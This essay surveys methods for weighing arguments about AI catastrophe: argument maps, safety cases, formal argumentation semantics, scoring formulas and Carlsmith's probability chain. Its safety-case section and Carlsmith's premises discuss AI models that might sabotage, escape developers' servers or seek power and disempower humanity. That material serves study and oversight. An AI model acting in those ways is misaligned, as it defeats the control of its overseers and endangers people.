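*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, an undated and unfinished exercise on a personal website, covers fewer arguments in more detail. It uses the Argument Interchange Format to map Nick Bostrom's case that superintelligence threatens humanity, Müller and Cannon's objection, and David Chalmers's analysis of the "singularity", a rapid rise to AI far beyond human ability. The mapmaker correctly placed Müller and Cannon's objection as an undercut, but treated their restatement of Bostrom's argument and his original as the same inference. As a result, the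 objection is attached to an argument that includes the thesis of instrumental convergence, a premise their restatement lacks.

The same exercise tests Chalmers's premise that AI somewhat smarter than people will create AI much smarter still. When the mapmaker entered reasons for and against it, the evaluation was a tie. Adding Chalmers's replies to the objections changed the result to favour the premise. A single new objection, that complexity slows progress, turned the result against it, and a possible answer from Chalmers restored the tie. None of these changes involved new evidence about AI, and the map recorded who had replied to whom but not how good the replies were. A companion page, *The Singularity*, notes that Chalmers later answered 26 responses, with "lots to unpick".

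Two other projects are less complete or harder to assess. *Formal Arguments*, part of a wiki with no author or date on the page, has a case for existential risk and a case against it. Each follows a template of premises, evidence, objections, responses and cruxes (findings that would change the conclusion). *Arguments Map*, a personal project from 2026, is meant to show people their position and what follows from it, but it is still a set of private notes. MTAIR, which attached probabilities to its map, belongs with the numerical models.

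| Test | AI Impacts | *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* | *Formal Arguments* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate an objection | Under an argument | On a premise or a step | Under a numbered case |
| Find the reply | Rarely | Yes, for one premise | Yes, by design |
| Assess the effect | A few verdicts in words | Accepted, rejected or tied | Invites a probability for each premise |
| Compare people | Names likely supporters | No | Readers note their own probabilities |
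| Update on evidence | Authors edit the page | Author redraws the map | Lists findings that would matter |

AI Impacts' revisions show how much its list of arguments depends on its authors' choices. In June 2024 the list had eleven arguments, including separate ones for small groups with destructive technology, lone actors and accidents. By August a single argument about catastrophic tools covered much of the same material, and the list also included an argument from expert opinion. These changes look sensible, but a reader who had objected to the argument about lone actors would have to work out where the objection now belongs.

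### Safety cases

Engineers have long used structured arguments to decide whether a system may operate. In a safety case, the developer argues that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, and a regulator or another evaluator checks the argument. Six British industries use this method. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers could do the same. It defines a catastrophe as any devastation above a chosen level, such as thousands of deaths, so a safety case can fail over events far less severe than extinction.

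The usual diagram is in goal structuring notation. Rectangles contain claims, which engineers call goals, and parallelograms contain explanations of how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. For example, the goal "the AI system will not cause a catastrophe" might break down into "the model will not leave the company's servers" and "the model will not develop weapons of mass destruction". The developer keeps breaking goals down until each one is small enough to support with evidence.

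Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument for these goals. The developer can argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well although it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Most of these contradict a premise of Leonard Dung's argument as applied to one system. The first, inability, contradicts the premise that the AI is capable of disempowering humanity, and the third, trustworthiness, contradicts the premise that it is misaligned or would act on bad goals. The match is incomplete because a safety case covers one developer's systems for a limited period, and the dangerous system may come from a company that never wrote a safety case.

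An argument from inability shows how much work it takes to support even a simple goal. A red team, people whose job is to find ways of causing harm, lists strategies by which the system or its users could cause a catastrophe, then designs test tasks that any such strategy would require. If the system fails these tasks even after being trained specifically to do them, the developer infers that it could not carry out the strategies. The list is the weak point, because users may later connect the model to other software in a way that the red team never tried. The developer has to argue that any resulting gain in capability will be small, or that someone will notice it in time.

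The basic diagram shows support for a conclusion but has no natural place for objections. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators review safety cases alongside "risk cases", which argue that the system is dangerous. They also want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. With both practices, safety cases would link objections to replies and take in new evidence better than any of the public maps do.

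Developers have adopted parts of this. The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case review before the external release of a model that reaches certain dangerous capability levels, and extends this to some large internal deployments. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible. Because the report gave its overall verdict in words instead of a number, the verdict is easier to defend but harder to compare with others.

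Clymer and colleagues allow for a probability on every node and mention 0.1 percent as a possible limit on the total probability of catastrophe. A developer could meet that limit by dividing catastrophe into ten possible outcomes and showing that each has a probability of at most 0.01 percent. Tests alone can hardly establish probabilities this small. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 trials, and real use may differ from the trials.

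The argument itself may also be wrong. If evaluators see a 2 percent chance that the case contains a serious mistake, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, this alone contributes 0.2 percent to the estimated risk, twice the limit. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on an argument that a model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but in trying they found ways to improve the case.

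### Evidence that mapping improves reasoning

The best evidence for the benefits of argument mapping comes from teaching. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied Princeton students who spent a semester mapping the arguments in academic texts. Between tests before and after the course, the students improved on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group. A gain of that size would lift an average student above roughly three quarters of untrained students.

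That is a large effect for one course, but the diagrams may not account for all of it. The researchers did not assign students to the course at random, and the students also had a lot of practice and feedback. They made their own maps, too, whereas someone who only reads a finished map of AI risk does much less work and may learn much less.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes informal polls of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of the arguments from the wiki, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500, which included no counterarguments, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. When counterarguments appeared below the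 argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it.

So people do seem to respond to objections they can see, though forty people are too few to show how strongly. The ratings also need caution because participants rated a control argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production and nothing more, as the third most compelling argument for a threat to humanity. Kialo users make a similar kind of judgment when they vote on a claim's impact, so a map that relied on those votes could be noisy in the same way.

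In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research nonprofit Ought tested whether people can judge an argument in pieces. Its researchers wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, then showed each participant a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. This sometimes worked, because an argument for a false claim tended to contain a step that looked implausible on its own. But participants often disagreed about whether a given step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps. People will probably disagree more about whether a future AI would seek power, because they can't check that by reading a short text, as they can with a claim about a film review.

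## Computing which arguments survive attack

Most public maps of AI risk leave the verdict to the reader. In *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, however, a program produced the verdicts on Chalmers's premise, and they changed as the mapmaker added replies. Programs of this kind follow rules from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. (Leonard Dung, who wrote the five-premise argument, is a different person.)

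Phan Minh Dung's paper begins with the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In its opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the other's government refuses to recognize theirs, and the second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then adds, "But your government is a terrorist government." If nobody answers, the first speaker wins under Dung's rules, whether or not the accusation is true.

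### The definitions

An abstract argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a record of which ones attack which. It leaves out what the arguments claim and how they reach their conclusions. The main definitions are these:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks a member of the set.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
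- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

An admissible set is a position that someone could hold in a debate, because it contains an answer to every attack on it. To find the grounded extension, we start with the unattacked arguments, add every argument they defend, and repeat until there are no more to add.

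Phan Minh Dung illustrates the difference with Richard Nixon, who was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. These two arguments attack each other. Each forms a preferred extension on its own because it attacks the other back, but the grounded extension is empty because both arguments are attacked. Each preferred extension is a position someone can defend, and any argument in the grounded extension belongs to all of those positions.

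### A chain of five arguments

Here is a short debate about AI catastrophe in which each argument attacks the one before it. (A published comparison of the views of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy runs along similar lines.)

- A: Misaligned AI will probably cause a catastrophe.
- B: Developers will correct faults gradually, as they appear.
- C: Some failures allow no second try.
- D: Defensive AIs will make those failures recoverable.
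- E: Defensive AIs will share the flaws of the systems they guard against.

No argument attacks E, so E is in the grounded extension. E defends C by attacking D, the only attacker of C, so C is in too. C likewise defends A by attacking B, the only attacker of A, so A is also in. The grounded extension is therefore {A, C, E}, which is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one, so the believer in catastrophe wins under all three semantics.

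Now somebody adds F, that different companies train their defensive AIs on different data and by different methods, so the AIs' flaws will differ. F attacks E, and nobody has answered it. F therefore defends D, which defends B, so the grounded extension becomes {B, D, F} and A is out. F is five attacks away from A, which Phan Minh Dung calls an indirect attack because the number is odd. E indirectly defends A because it is four attacks away, an even number.

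We could also say that E and F contradict each other, so each attacks the other. Every argument in the debate then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The two preferred extensions, {A, C, E} and {B, D, F}, are the complete positions of the two sides. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* reaches the same deadlock over Chalmers's premise. It concludes that such a map shows possible alternatives, and that breaking the deadlock means examining the opposing arguments more closely.

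So one technical point about training data can reverse or suspend the verdict on AI catastrophe, even though nobody has said anything new about A or B. This is reasonable if the dispute depends on F. But an argument may also be unanswered because it is obscure or was posted an hour ago. On a map that anybody can edit, the side that adds the last objection wins until somebody replies.

The verdict also doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. When A is in, "probably" could still mean 55 percent or 95 percent.

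### Loops and computing time

Phan Minh Dung proved that in a finite framework without loops, the grounded extension is the only preferred extension and the only stable one. Cautious and bold rules can therefore give different results only when arguments attack each other directly or in a circle. Debates about AI contain many such loops because people often contradict each other.

The choice of rules can matter when believers in catastrophe disagree among themselves. Suppose one believer rejects B because AI will take over too fast for anyone to correct it. Another expects slow progress but thinks companies will make too much money from faulty systems to fix them. Their arguments attack each other over speed, and both attack B. The grounded extension is empty because every argument again has an attacker. Yet both preferred extensions contain A, because B fails whichever believer is right.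 A reader who used only the grounded extension would wrongly conclude that the disagreement leaves the case for catastrophe undecided. Katja Grace's outline, which includes rapid and gradual routes to a bad future, could easily lead to a map like this one.

A different weakness of stable extensions is that some frameworks don't have any. Phan Minh Dung shows this with a matchmaking problem in which three people each love the next one in a circle. Any couple among them is unstable, because one partner could leave for the third person, who would welcome it. Dung attributes this to the situation being modeled rather than to the framework. Some real situations have no stable solution, so an accurate model of them has none either.

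A computer can find the grounded extension quickly even in a large graph. Preferred extensions are harder to compute. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one of them is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the graph grows. Deciding whether it belongs to all of them is thought to be harder still. A graph can also have a very large number of preferred extensions. If it consists of twenty separate pairs, and the two arguments in each pair attack each other, it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A map of AI risk would have at most a few thousand arguments, so computing time will rarely be the main obstacle, but the map could have too many preferred extensions for anyone to read.

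### Support and degrees of strength

In Phan Minh Dung's framework, an argument can help another only by attacking its attackers. Bipolar frameworks add support links. Graded frameworks also give each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength apart from the other arguments. A formula then turns the base scores into final strengths.

Several recent systems use a formula called DF-QuAD, which *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives in full. For each argument, we subtract every attacker's strength from 1 and multiply the results, then do the same for the supporters. The difference is

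g = ∏(1 − attacker's strength) − ∏(1 − supporter's strength),

where a product with nothing in it counts as 1. If g is negative, the attackers are ahead, and an argument with base score β ends up with a strength of β + βg. If g is positive, the supporters are ahead, and its strength is β + (1 − β)g. An argument with one attacker of strength s and no supporters therefore has a strength of β(1 − s).

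Suppose every argument in the chain from A to E has a base score of 0.5. E has no attackers and stays at 0.5. D falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. C is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, B is about 0.313 and A is about 0.344. Adding F, the objection that reversed the verdict under Dung's rules, lowers A by less than 0.02, to 0.328.

A remote objection should perhaps have a small effect, so this looks like an improvement, but the effect is small only because β is set to 0.5. F lowers E by β², and each of the four remaining steps multiplies the change by β, so A falls by β⁶, which is 0.016 if β is 0.5 and 0.53 if β is 0.9.

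| State of the debate | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Strength of A, base scores 0.5 | Strength of A, base scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E only | {A, C, E} | {A, C, E} | 0.344 | 0.753 |
| F attacks E | {B, D, F} | {B, D, F} | 0.328 | 0.222 |
| E and F attack each other | Empty | {A, C, E} and {B, D, F} | 0.333 | 0.474 |

With base scores of 1, adding F takes A from 1 to 0, as under Dung's rules. Anyone can make F matter a great deal by giving all the arguments high base scores, or matter less by choosing 0.5, so we need an independent reason for the scores.

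Researchers have taken base scores from probabilities, users' votes and the trustworthiness of a source. Votes are easy to collect, but Kialo's votes mix the truth of a claim with its relevance. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* describes a version that can separate the two by giving each link its own weight. The formula multiplies an attacker's strength by its link's weight, so a reader can consider an objection true and still reduce its effect.

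Probabilities are an imperfect fit for the formula. Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true and that each has a probability of 0.5. If B attacks A, DF-QuAD lowers A to 0.25, while probability theory leaves it at 0.5. The original 0.5 already allowed for the possibility that B is true, and the formula subtracts for it again. To avoid this, people would have to score A as if they had never heard of B, which is hard for someone who has followed the AI debate for years.

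Support links allow another kind of double counting. Adding an argument from expert opinion that supports A with a strength of 0.5 raises A from 0.344 to 0.594. Ten such arguments would raise it to 0.843, even if all ten were the same argument in different words. AI Impacts warned that its ten arguments overlap in this way.

It is also unclear what the final number measures. Prakken's *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* separates logical strength (how well the premises and the wider debate support a conclusion) from dialectical strength (how well an argument holds up in a discussion) and rhetorical strength (how well it persuades an audience). These can conflict. "AI will have bad goals, so it will cause a catastrophe" has one step for critics to attack. "AI will have bad goals, so it will seek power, so it will cause a catastrophe" has two, but it may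 persuade people who would accept each small step but reject the big one. The longer version may therefore be rhetorically stronger but dialectically weaker.

Many graded methods, including DF-QuAD, rank an argument that nobody has attacked above one whose defenders have answered every attack. In DF-QuAD, A has a strength of 0.5 when it stands alone, and without supporters it stays below 0.5 as long as any attacker has a strength above zero. A case for AI catastrophe that nobody had examined would thus score higher than one that had survived twenty years of criticism. Prakken (2024), in *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength*, measures strength by the number of ways an argument could still be successfully attacked as the debate grows. Most of the principles that other researchers had proposed for argument strength do not hold for this measure.

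### Putting the premises back

ASPIC+ is a formal system that adds the structure Phan Minh Dung's framework leaves out. The user writes down premises and rules, and a program builds the arguments and finds the attacks among them. Rules are either strict, when the conclusion must follow, or defeasible, when it usually follows. Premises can be attacked unless they are axioms. Prakken and de Winter's *Abstraction in Argumentation* summarizes the three kinds of attack. An argument can undercut a defeasible rule that another argument uses, undermine that argument by contradicting one of its premises, or rebut it by contradicting the conclusion of a defeasible step.

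Critics can attack Leonard Dung's five-premise argument only on its premises, because its steps are strict and a strict step can't be rebutted or undercut. Müller and Cannon's objection counts as an undercut only if the step it attacks is defeasible.

The user can also rank arguments by strength. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target, but an undercut always succeeds. The program then uses Phan Minh Dung's rules to compute the extensions from the successful attacks.

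In the chain about AI, C concludes that some failures allow no second try, and D concludes that those failures are recoverable. If both conclusions rest on defeasible steps, C and D rebut each other, so the chain should also have had an arrow from C to D. The missing arrow makes no difference as long as E defeats D. But once F defeats E, C and D are deadlocked, which leaves A and B undecided too. The grounded extension is then only {F}, so F suspends the verdict on A instead of reversing it.

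Ranking C and D by strength resolves the deadlock. If C is stronger, D's attack on it fails. The grounded extension becomes {A, C, F}, and the believer wins despite F. If D is stronger, the grounded extension is {B, D, F}, as it was originally. F's effect on the debate therefore depends on a comparison between C and D that nobody can make from the letters and arrows alone.

Prakken and de Winter give a simpler example of the same problem, taken from earlier researchers. Tom wants to go hiking because he and his friends have time. Ben points to clouds and expects rain. Tom replies that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds are not mist but won't grow, so it will stay dry and the friends can go. If we draw this as a chain in which each argument attacks the one before, Dan's argument defeats Tom's reply, so Ben's argument survives and defeats the original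 case for hiking, even though Dan was arguing for the hike.

The earlier researchers concluded that the framework needed support links, so they redrew the example with Dan's argument supporting the hike, and the verdict changed to going. Prakken and de Winter instead wrote out the premises and rules in ASPIC+. The arguments for and against the hike were then both tenable, because nobody had settled what the clouds meant. The same conversation therefore produced three verdicts, depending on how someone turned it into a graph. Prakken and de Winter's main criticism of abstraction is that in real debates we can always look at the arguments themselves, so anyone who uses only the abstract graph is deliberately ignoring information.

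Still, abstraction let Phan Minh Dung prove results about several systems of reasoning at once, as well as about games and matchmaking, because all of them fit the same framework. ASPIC+ depends on those results. Modgil's *Revisiting Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* argues that extra relations between arguments can become statements in the debate itself, which turns the graph back into a plain Dung framework. For example, "C is a stronger argument than D" would be a claim that people could attack, instead of a setting chosen by whoever runs the program. Prakken and de Winter themselves would keep abstract frameworks, provided researchers combine them with an account of what the arguments contain.

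Modgil's suggestion seems right for AI risk, where people disagree about the strength of arguments as much as about anything else. But it takes more work, because somebody has to write out every premise and rule before the program can start. Two careful people may also write them differently.

### Whether people judge by these rules

In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010), Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which C attacks B and B attacks A. They approached twenty people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one problem, A was that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. B was that the battery works because someone changed it today, and C was that nobody changed it because the garage was closed today. Participants rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7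 (certainly true).

On average over six such problems, people's confidence in A was 5.9 when they saw A alone, 4.0 after they saw B, and 5.2 after they also saw C. C therefore restored about three fifths of the confidence lost to B, whereas under Dung's rules it restores A completely. DF-QuAD with base scores of 0.5 gives the same general pattern, with A scoring 0.5 alone, 0.25 after B is added, and 0.375 after C is added.

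In another experiment, with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared this case with one in which two contradictory arguments both attack B, as in the quarrel between the two believers. For instance, one argument was that Cody is a rabbit and therefore not a bird, and the other that Cody is a cat and therefore not a bird. Confidence in A recovered as much as with a single defender. This is evidence for preferred extensions, which always include A in such cases, and against the grounded extension, which is empty.

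Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the simple case online and got complete answers from 103 people. Average confidence in A was 5.61 when people saw it alone and 5.21 after they saw B and C, so the recovery was again incomplete. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that seeing one objection leads people to think of others. If so, people who saw all three arguments at once might have been more confident in A, but their average was 5.12, about the same as when B and C came later.

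Another possible explanation is that participants pictured a different graph. "The battery works" and "the battery does not work" contradict each other, so a participant might reasonably think that A and B attack each other. Cramer and Guillaume found in an earlier experiment that some people read such examples this way. If these participants did too, their lower confidence in A may follow correctly from applying Dung's rules to a graph the researchers didn't intend.

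Polberg and Hunter (2017) report differences of this kind as a main result in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*. They showed people dialogues in five stages and asked at each stage how much they agreed with the statements, why, and how the statements were related. People often drew links the researchers had not intended, or were sure that two statements were connected but unsure how. They saw supporting links that Dung's notion of defence does not cover, and expressed finer degrees of agreement than accept, reject and undecided. They also relied on private knowledge that they did not always disclose, and new, correct information did not necessarily change their minds. Polberg and Hunter regard these findings as indicative because the study was exploratory.

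The findings still give little hope that a shared graph will settle the AI debate. Someone who thinks B is obviously true for reasons missing from the graph will keep believing it after C appears. The graph would help more if that person added those reasons so that others could attack them.

Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, tried to keep students' private knowledge from affecting their answers by inventing an island with buried treasure. Islanders said where to dig and which other islanders were untrustworthy. After discussing the arguments in small groups, 61 students marked each one as accepted, rejected or undecided. The twelve frameworks contained 60 arguments in all. Grounded extensions predicted 75.0 percent of the students' answers and preferred extensions 68.4 percent, compared with about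 a third for guessing.

This seems to contradict Rahwan and colleagues, but the task explains much of the difference. Under the grounded rules, 48 of the 60 arguments were undecided, so anyone who ticked "undecided" whenever there was some reason for doubt would have matched the grounded prediction most of the time. Of the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 answered in line with the grounded rules throughout. The best predictor for the other 27 was CF2, a rule that divides a graph into groups of arguments connected by loops and settles one group after another. It predicted about 80 percent of their answers correctly, against 74 percent for preferred extensions. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that many students chose the simpler strategy because the problems were hard. A real map of AI risk would be much harder, so its readers may also end up undecided about nearly everything.

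These experiments don't show which rules are correct. As Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out, people are bad at reasoning about probabilities, but nobody rejects probability theory for that reason. Prakken likewise thinks that comparing a theory of argument with how people argue can only partly validate it. The experiments are more useful as a warning to anyone who publishes a map, because an objection with a perfectly good reply may still leave readers less confident than if they had seen neither.

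### Graphs that language models build and score

*MArgE* (2025) describes a method called ArgLLMs, in which a language model generates arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base score. A program then uses one of these formulas to compute the claim's strength, and labels the claim true if the result is at least 0.5 and false otherwise. The advantage over asking the model directly is that a user can see which argument produced the answer and dispute it.

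The threshold makes the choice of base scores even more important. In the chain from A to E, with every base score at 0.5, A has a strength of 0.344 and the program would label it false, although A was in the grounded extension under Dung's rules. If a claim starts at 0.5 and has no supporters, a single attacker of any strength makes the program label it false, however well someone has answered that attacker. ArgLLMs avoids the most extreme cases by generating a supporter as well as an attacker, but the answer then depends on which of the two the model scores higher.

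*MArgE* merges arguments from several language models into one graph, so the choice of arguments doesn't depend on a single model. This should help if the models produce different arguments. If they were trained on largely the same texts, they may instead produce the same argument several times, and DF-QuAD would count each copy separately unless the merging step removed the duplicates.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains a model to generate better arguments by rewarding it based on what the graph computes from them. It fixes the base score of the claim at 0.5, so the model's initial rating of the claim can't decide the result, and it adds "uncertain" to the possible answers. It also allows any number of arguments on each side. But its graphs are only one level deep, so they can't include replies to objections. In the debate about catastrophe, B would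 appear as an attacker of A, but C could appear only as a direct reason for A, and the graph wouldn't show that C answers B.

Other systems start from existing debates. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses graphs of this kind, with DF-QuAD, to evaluate language models' summaries of parliamentary debates. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) uses language models to extract arguments and applies a different formula, quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths of the supporters, subtracts those of the attackers, and reduces the effect of small differences. For the chain with base scores of 0.5, quadratic energy gives A a strength of 0.425 before F and 0.424 after, where DF-QuAD gave 0.344 and 0.328. The arguments and base scores are the same, so the difference between the two sets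 of results comes entirely from the formula.

Researchers can test these systems on factual claims with known answers, and keep whichever formula and base scores do best. They can't do the same for "misaligned AI will probably cause a catastrophe", because nobody knows the correct label. A system that did well on factual claims might still help find objections that a human mapmaker had missed, but its accuracy on those claims would be little evidence about whether 0.344 is a sensible strength for A.

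## Multiplying probabilities along a chain of premises

A probability has a definite meaning, unlike a strength of 0.344, which has no agreed interpretation. Leonard Dung invited readers to assign probabilities to his five premises. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already assigned probabilities to the premises of a similar argument while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Much of the later work on the probability of AI catastrophe starts from his figures.

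### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand fairly accurately what they could do with more power over people and the world. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). In shortened form, his premises about the period up to 2070 are:

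| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
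| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically have. Barnett's objection that human loss of power might not be so bad therefore applies to premise 6. Carlsmith gives that possibility a 5 percent probability and admits he hasn't thought about it much. The objection that developers will correct faults as they appear applies to premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before any very costly one, so premise 4 holds only if people don't respond adequately to the smaller ones.

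The chain makes it easy to calculate how much an objection to one premise changes the total. Halving any of the six probabilities halves the total. Lowering premise 5 from 40 to 30 percent reduces the total from 5.1 to 3.9 percent, while lowering premise 6 from 95 to 85 percent reduces it only to 4.6 percent, because ten points is a larger share of 40 than of 95.

Multiplying is correct here only because each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 65 percent for premise 4 is the chance of very costly power-seeking in a future where people can build these systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to build. The unconditional chance is far lower, about 13.5 percent if such power-seeking can't happen unless the first three premises hold. Multiplying unconditional figures would count the doubt about premise 1 six times, the doubt about premise 2 five times,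 and so on, giving about 0.003 percent, nearly 2,000 times too low.

Carlsmith describes his result as a lower bound because AI systems could seize power even if some of the six premises are false, and he would add a percentage point or two to account for this. He also tried low and high figures for each premise, which gave overall probabilities from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. He rounds the results of both versions to 5 percent, but the three-premise product is slightly too low. Any future in which all six premises are true also satisfies the three, so the shorter version can't be less probable than the longer one. Its last figure would have to be at least 23 percent for the two to be consistent. Rounding easily explains a gap this small,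 and Carlsmith says that small differences are in the noise.

### The first two premises in late 2026

If premise 1 is now certain and nothing else changes, the product rises to 7.9 percent. If premise 2 is also certain, it rises to 9.9 percent.

Premises 1 and 2 are both close to certain. The strongest models of late 2026 work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have helped to solve open problems in mathematics. People can still argue about whether any existing system has all three of Carlsmith's properties, since being able to prove theorems doesn't give a system much power by itself, but premise 1 allows more than forty years to develop whatever is missing. Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 was that planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, so companies would rely on collections of specialized systems. The leading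 companies are instead competing to sell general-purpose agents.

The 9.9 percent figure would be right if we had learned only that the first two premises are true. But we have also learned roughly when these systems arrive and how developers build them, which affects the probabilities of the other four. Carlsmith doubted premise 3 partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling an AI's objectives. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers have much less time, and premises 4 and 5 could come true over more years before 2070. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, likewise gave humanity much better odds if AGI came only after 2070. However, researchers can now study real systems instead of imagined ones, and Barnett and colleagues argue that each generation has become more controllable.

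Changes to the later probabilities could easily outweigh the effect of learning that the first two premises are true. If both are certain, raising premise 3 from 40 to 60 percent gives a total of 14.8 percent. Lowering it to 20 percent gives 4.9 percent, slightly less than Carlsmith's original total.

Carlsmith announced in May 2022 that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he did not publish new figures for the premises. Setting the first two premises to 100 percent would have raised his original product only to 9.9 percent, so he had probably also become more worried about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain. He may have raised his probability for premise 5. In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, he wrote that he had been thinking of revising it because futures with a trillion dollars of damage and futures with complete disempowerment seemed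 more closely linked than he had allowed.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each one a 50 percent chance and multiplied them to get about a 2 percent chance of winning. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this forecast to illustrate a general way of making almost anything look improbable.

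He describes three errors. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had happened, so the probabilities they give later stages are too low. They treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, so every extra stage lowers the total. Careful people are especially prone to this last error because they have read so much about overconfidence. If the right probability for each of six stages is 95 percent, the total is 74 percent, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 85 percent gets 38 percent.

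Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that all his figures were conditional on the earlier stages. He said he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far likelier than the rest, and he wanted to see more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. The person who reposted the exchange partly defended Yudkowsky, arguing that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 percent chance that somebody would be successfully frozen and stay frozen. If that did happen, it would probably be because cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make the technology for reviving people likelier. Making that adjustment properly for some thirty separate events is hard.

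Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith. If people give each of *n* stages about 50 percent to look reasonable, the total drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six stages and 12.5 percent for three. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two. For the three-premise version, Soares himself gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. For the six-premise version he gave 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. His estimate fell by eight points when he split the argument more finely, although logically it should not have fallen.

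This is decent evidence that the bias exists, but its effect is far too small to explain why Soares is at 69 percent and Carlsmith at 5 percent on the same six premises. They differ most on premises 3 and 5, and they gave reasons for both. On premise 5, Soares thinks an AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage would usually be capable of killing everyone, so there would rarely be a warning first. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked strong reactions.

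Carlsmith also wrote his argument in positive terms, with survival as the conclusion, to try to guard against framing effects. Soares objected that this version lists several ways to survive, any one of which is enough, so moderate probabilities raise the chance of survival just as they lower the chance of catastrophe in the original. He wanted an argument in which survival requires many things to go right, such as humanity having at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions, figures he stressed were not his own, gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

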